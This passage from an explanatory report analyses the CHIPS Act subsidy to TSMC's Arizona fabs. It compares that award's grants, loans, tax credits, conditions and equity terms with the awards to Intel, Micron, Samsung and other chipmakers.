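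AI demand is at least as good an explanation. TSMC's revenue grew by 32 percent in 2025, and on the day of the July 2026 pledge it raised its 2026 sales growth forecast to more than 40 percent. James reported that TSMC might spend up to $64 billion on new capacity in 2026, compared with about $41 billion in 2025. A company growing this fast needs more fabs somewhere, and many of its largest customers are American. Tariffs may have influenced where TSMC put the fabs more than whether it built them.

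Neither explanation shows that the 2024 award was unnecessary. TSMC agreed to the third fab in April 2024, before Trump's election and at a time when demand for AI chips was far below its current level. The early fabs may also have made the later ones easier to build, because by 2025 TSMC had trained workers, local suppliers and a working fab in Phoenix. If so, the award contributed indirectly to the expansion, though it is hard to say how much.

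Published estimates don't establish how much is due to the award. In May 2024 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a lobby group for US chip companies that had campaigned for the CHIPS Act, and Boston Consulting Group projected that the United States would have 14 percent of the world's chip capacity by 2032, compared with 8 percent if the act had not passed. That forecast covers the whole industry and includes the effect of the tax credit. Commerce estimates, according to GAO, that the projects it funded will raise the US share of leading-edge logic production from zero in 2022 to 20 percent by 2030. But that estimate counts everything the funded projects will make, including chips from fabs that TSMC would have built anyway.

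The award probably led TSMC to commit to the third fab earlier than it otherwise would have. TSMC might well have built that fab eventually, given what it has promised since without a new grant. If so, the government mostly paid for an earlier commitment, perhaps by a year or two, and for a contract that gives TSMC a financial reason to finish the fab even if AI demand falls or a later president drops the tariffs.

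## How does the package compare with other CHIPS Act awards?

TSMC has the largest package in the program, but only because of its loan. GAO lists awards to 19 companies as of July 2025, and TSMC's $11.565 billion was almost a third of the combined grants and loans. Intel received $1.3 billion more in grants than TSMC. The table shows the six largest awards and SK hynix's, the only award besides TSMC's that includes a loan.

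| | Grant | Loan | Total | Share of all funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | $6.565 billion | $5 billion | $11.565 billion | 31.7% |
| Intel | $7.865 billion | None | $7.865 billion | 21.6% |
| Micron | $6.440 billion | None | $6.440 billion | 17.7% |
| Samsung | $4.745 billion | None | $4.745 billion | 13.0% |
| Texas Instruments | $1.610 billion | None | $1.610 billion | 4.4% |
| GlobalFoundries | $1.587 billion | None | $1.587 billion | 4.4% |
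| SK hynix | $458 million | $500 million | $958 million | 2.6% |

GAO's figures leave out the Secure Enclave, a program to supply chips to the military and intelligence agencies. Congress funded it from the same $39 billion, and Intel won up to $3 billion under it in September 2024. Including that award, Intel's grants come to about $10.9 billion, nearly as much as TSMC's grant and loan together. But the Secure Enclave pays for a specific military need, so it isn't quite the same kind of subsidy.

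### Is TSMC's award generous for a project of its size?

The next table compares the five largest awards, and SK hynix's, with each company's planned spending. Most of the spending figures come from official award pages, such as NIST's *Intel Corporation (Ohio)* and *Samsung Electronics (Texas)*. The Texas Instruments figure comes from a Utah development agency quoted in Commerce's bulletin *Biden-Harris Administration Announces CHIPS Incentives Awards*.

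| | Planned spending | Grant as a share | Grant and loan as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | More than $65 billion | 10% | 18% |
| Intel | Nearly $90 billion | 9% | 9% |
| Micron (April 2024 terms) | $50 billion by 2030 | 12% | 12% |
| Samsung | Over $37 billion | 13% | 13% |
| Texas Instruments | More than $18 billion | 9% | 9% |
| SK hynix | $3.87 billion | 12% | 25% |

For Micron, the table compares the $6.14 billion grant with the $50 billion first stage in the White House's *President Biden Announces up to $6.1 Billion Preliminary Agreement with Micron* (2024). NIST's *Micron (New York)* gives a total of up to $150 billion over two decades, which would make the grant's share 4 percent, but that total includes later fabs that the award doesn't fund.

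TSMC's grant is in the middle of the group, and all six grants are within Commerce's guideline of 5 to 15 percent. The range is narrow partly because, according to GAO, Commerce wanted to avoid appearing to unfairly give some companies larger awards than others.

GAO also calculated awards as a share of each project's cost, and found a range of 4.6 to 38.8 percent with a median of 14.2 percent. These percentages appear to include loans, because they cover what GAO calls "facility funding," and its total of $26.7 billion in facility funding for Arizona, New York and Texas is only correct if it includes TSMC's $5 billion loan. The comparable figure for TSMC is therefore about 18 percent, which is above the median, rather than the 10 percent for its grant alone. Counting a dollar of lending the same as a dollar of grant overstates TSMC's subsidy, so the grant column in the table above is a fairer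 comparison.

Commerce Secretary Lutnick has used a stricter standard, telling senators in June 2025 that "4% or less" of a project's value seemed a more appropriate award. According to the Congressional Research Service, TSMC and Micron have both met that standard by raising their planned investment. TSMC's grant is about 4 percent of the $165 billion it had pledged by June 2025, and 2.5 percent of its current $265 billion plan. But the grant still covers only the first three fabs, and the subsidy for those fabs hasn't changed.

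### How does the tax credit affect the comparison?

For all six companies in the second table, the investment tax credit could be worth at least twice as much as the grant. The credit also makes their total subsidies more alike, because every company gets the same rate on qualified spending without having to negotiate.

The credit covers buildings and equipment for making chips, but not land or offices.

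The simple estimate of $16 billion for TSMC's credit applies the original 25 percent rate to all of its spending. A more realistic estimate would leave out some of the spending and use the 35 percent rate for the two fabs that open after 2025. If $12 billion of the first fab's cost qualifies at 25 percent and $40 billion of the other two fabs' cost qualifies at 35 percent, the credit would be worth $3 billion plus $14 billion, or $17 billion. Together with the grant, TSMC would receive about $23.6 billion, or 36 percent of the project's cost. These inputs are assumptions, but the grant would be well under half of the total subsidy with any plausible inputs.

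The two rates favor companies that finish later. Micron's first New York fab is due to open in 2030 and should get 35 percent on everything that qualifies, while TSMC's first fab opened in late 2024 and gets 25 percent on most of its cost. That ten-point difference is larger than the gap between any two grants in the table. On $12 billion of spending, the difference would be worth $1.2 billion.

Only one project received more than 35 percent of its cost from Commerce, and it was not eligible for the credit. According to GAO, that ineligibility and the project's potential national security benefits were main reasons for the large award.

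### Why do so few companies have loans?

Commerce could support up to $75 billion in loans and loan guarantees, but its first 19 awards included only $5.5 billion in loans. It had offered far more, including an $11 billion loan to Intel in March 2024, according to a news report republished by TechWorld BD. A month later it offered Micron up to $7.5 billion in loans, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Micron Clinches Total of up to $13.6 Billion in US Grants, Loans*.

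Neither Intel's nor Micron's final award includes a loan. If both had kept the full loans originally proposed, Intel's package would have been worth almost $19 billion and Micron's almost $14 billion, and TSMC's would have been the third largest.

Intel chose not to finalize its loan, according to TechWorld BD, which gives no reason. Intel may have declined because government loans save large companies fairly little, as the worked example for TSMC suggests. This explanation is less convincing for Intel because it was laying off 15,000 workers in 2024 and probably had more use for cheap credit than TSMC did. Intel may also have disliked the conditions or not wanted more debt on any terms.

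TSMC kept its loan but doesn't seem to have used it, and keeping the option may have cost it very little. So TSMC may rank first in the program largely because it kept a loan it didn't need.

SK hynix also kept its loan, which is larger than its grant and equal to 13 percent of its project's cost, compared with about 8 percent for TSMC's loan.

Loans remained rare in later awards. In January 2025, the Commerce Department had 15 preliminary agreements that included a total of $350 million in loans, according to its inspector general's report *Commerce CHIPS Act Programs*. Neither Bosch nor Powerex received a loan in its final award. The only new borrower was USA Rare Earth, a mining and magnet company with a $1.3 billion loan.

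### Which awards changed during negotiations?

TSMC's grant stayed at $6.6 billion between the preliminary and final terms, but Samsung's fell by about a quarter. In April 2024, Commerce offered Samsung $6.4 billion toward an investment of more than $40 billion. In December, it awarded $4.745 billion toward an investment of just over $37 billion. Samsung's planned spending had fallen by only about 8 percent, so Commerce also reduced the share of the investment it paid for, from about 16 percent to 13 percent.

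Samsung had narrowed its project. The preliminary plan included an advanced packaging plant in Taylor, Texas, according to the industry association SEMI, but NIST doesn't list one in the final award. Data Center Dynamics' *Samsung, Texas Instruments, and Amkor finalize CHIPS Act funding agreements* also mentions reports that Samsung had decided to withdraw staff from Taylor after repeated delays. The narrower project and the trouble at Taylor probably both contributed to the cut, though the original offer was also slightly above Commerce's 15 percent guideline.

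Intel's grant fell from $8.5 billion to $7.865 billion. A senior official said the reduction was "really driven" by the $3 billion Secure Enclave award, according to Semafor's *Intel’s final chips grant shrinks* (2024). The official denied that it was related to Intel's financial problems, but acknowledged that economic and market developments came up during due diligence. According to Silicon UK's *US To Reduce Intel’s $8.5bn Award Amidst Business Troubles*, which cites The New York Times, the cut took account of Intel's reduced expansion plans. Both explanations could be partly true. With the Secure Enclave award included, Intel's total was still well above the original $8.5 billion.

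Micron's final grant of nearly $6.2 billion was close to its preliminary one, according to Fortune's *Micron gets $6.2 billion chips award to spur plant expansion* (2024). In June 2025, Commerce added $275 million when Micron expanded its US plans. TSMC had pledged to invest another $100 billion three months earlier but received no extra grant.

Micron is also probably the unnamed company that GAO says delayed two projects by two years in exchange for adding a third. In January 2025, $4.6 billion of Micron's award was for two fabs in New York. By July, the New York amount had fallen to $3.4 billion, and $1.2 billion was for a second fab in Idaho. Micron later announced that its first New York fab would open in 2030 instead of 2028.

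### Are TSMC's conditions stricter than other companies'?

TSMC's conditions are now much stricter than Intel's. In August 2025, Commerce removed all of Intel's unfinished milestones. It agreed to treat Intel's six projects as complete once the company had spent $7.865 billion on eligible costs, the size of its grant. Intel had already spent that much, and GAO reports that the company has since received the full grant.

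Intel's award included $1.5 billion for a planned fab in Ohio, which Intel had delayed from 2026 to 2030. In July 2025, Intel said it might cancel the project if it couldn't find more customers. It was still building the fab in June 2026, but under the new terms of its award, it could apparently keep the $1.5 billion even if it stopped. TSMC, by contrast, can collect the rest of the money for its third fab only if it completes the milestones.

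In return for the easier terms, Intel gave the government 9.9 percent of its shares, worth $8.9 billion at the time. The deal covered $5.7 billion of the grant that Commerce had not yet paid and $3.2 billion from the Secure Enclave program.

The differences from other companies are smaller. Samsung's grant depends partly on "technology" milestones, which NIST doesn't mention for TSMC. This may be because Samsung's award includes a research fab for processes still in development, while TSMC had agreed to bring specific processes to Arizona. Samsung's Texas subsidiary accepted a five-year ban on stock buybacks like TSMC's, while Micron accepted only "certain conditions" on buybacks. Micron's terms sound looser, but they could matter more if the other two companies' bans cover only the subsidiaries.

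### Should the government have asked TSMC for shares?

The first 19 awards did not originally require shares, but Commerce now considers how much equity a company will offer when it sets the size of an award. In 2026, USA Rare Earth gave Commerce $277 million in equity for a grant of the same amount. It also provided warrants worth about $302 million for its loan, or 23 cents for each dollar of lending. Two other new recipients, Vulcan Elements and affiliates of Crucible Metals, also gave equity. TSMC guaranteed its Arizona subsidiary's loan, but there is no public sign that it gave any shares or warrants.

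The rise in Intel's share price is the best argument for taking equity. The government's stake was worth about $44.6 billion in July 2026, five times its value eleven months earlier. That is more than the total of $31.7 billion in grants that Commerce has awarded under the program. Upside sharing is unlikely to bring in a comparable amount because Commerce set the profit thresholds so high. However, the government won't realize the gain until it sells, and Intel's shares could have fallen instead.

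Equity agreements can also influence what a company does. The government can buy another 5 percent of Intel at $20 a share if Intel's stake in its chip manufacturing business falls below 51 percent. Intel's chief financial officer said the deal was intended to discourage the company from selling that business.

A company that gives up shares worth as much as its grant has sold stock and received little or no subsidy. That could still help a smaller company that has trouble raising money. TSMC had plenty of cash, and Commerce's problem was that it could choose to build in Taiwan instead. A grant made Arizona more profitable for TSMC, which a sale of shares at market price would not have done. TSMC might also have refused to sell, since its executives reportedly discussed returning the money if the government asked for a stake.

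Critics cited by the Congressional Research Service warn that government ownership can lead to "inefficiency, politicization, and favoritism." Commerce has a conflict of interest because it now holds a large stake in Intel while also deciding whether TSMC, one of Intel's main competitors, has met its milestones. The government's ownership may also be insecure, since Intel told investors that the courts, Congress or a later administration could void parts of the arrangement.

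For TSMC, a grant tied to milestones was probably better than taking shares, because the government mainly wanted to get the fabs built. Commerce could still have asked for more of the profits by setting lower thresholds for upside sharing. That would have given taxpayers a better chance of benefiting from the AI boom, though TSMC might have wanted a larger grant in exchange.
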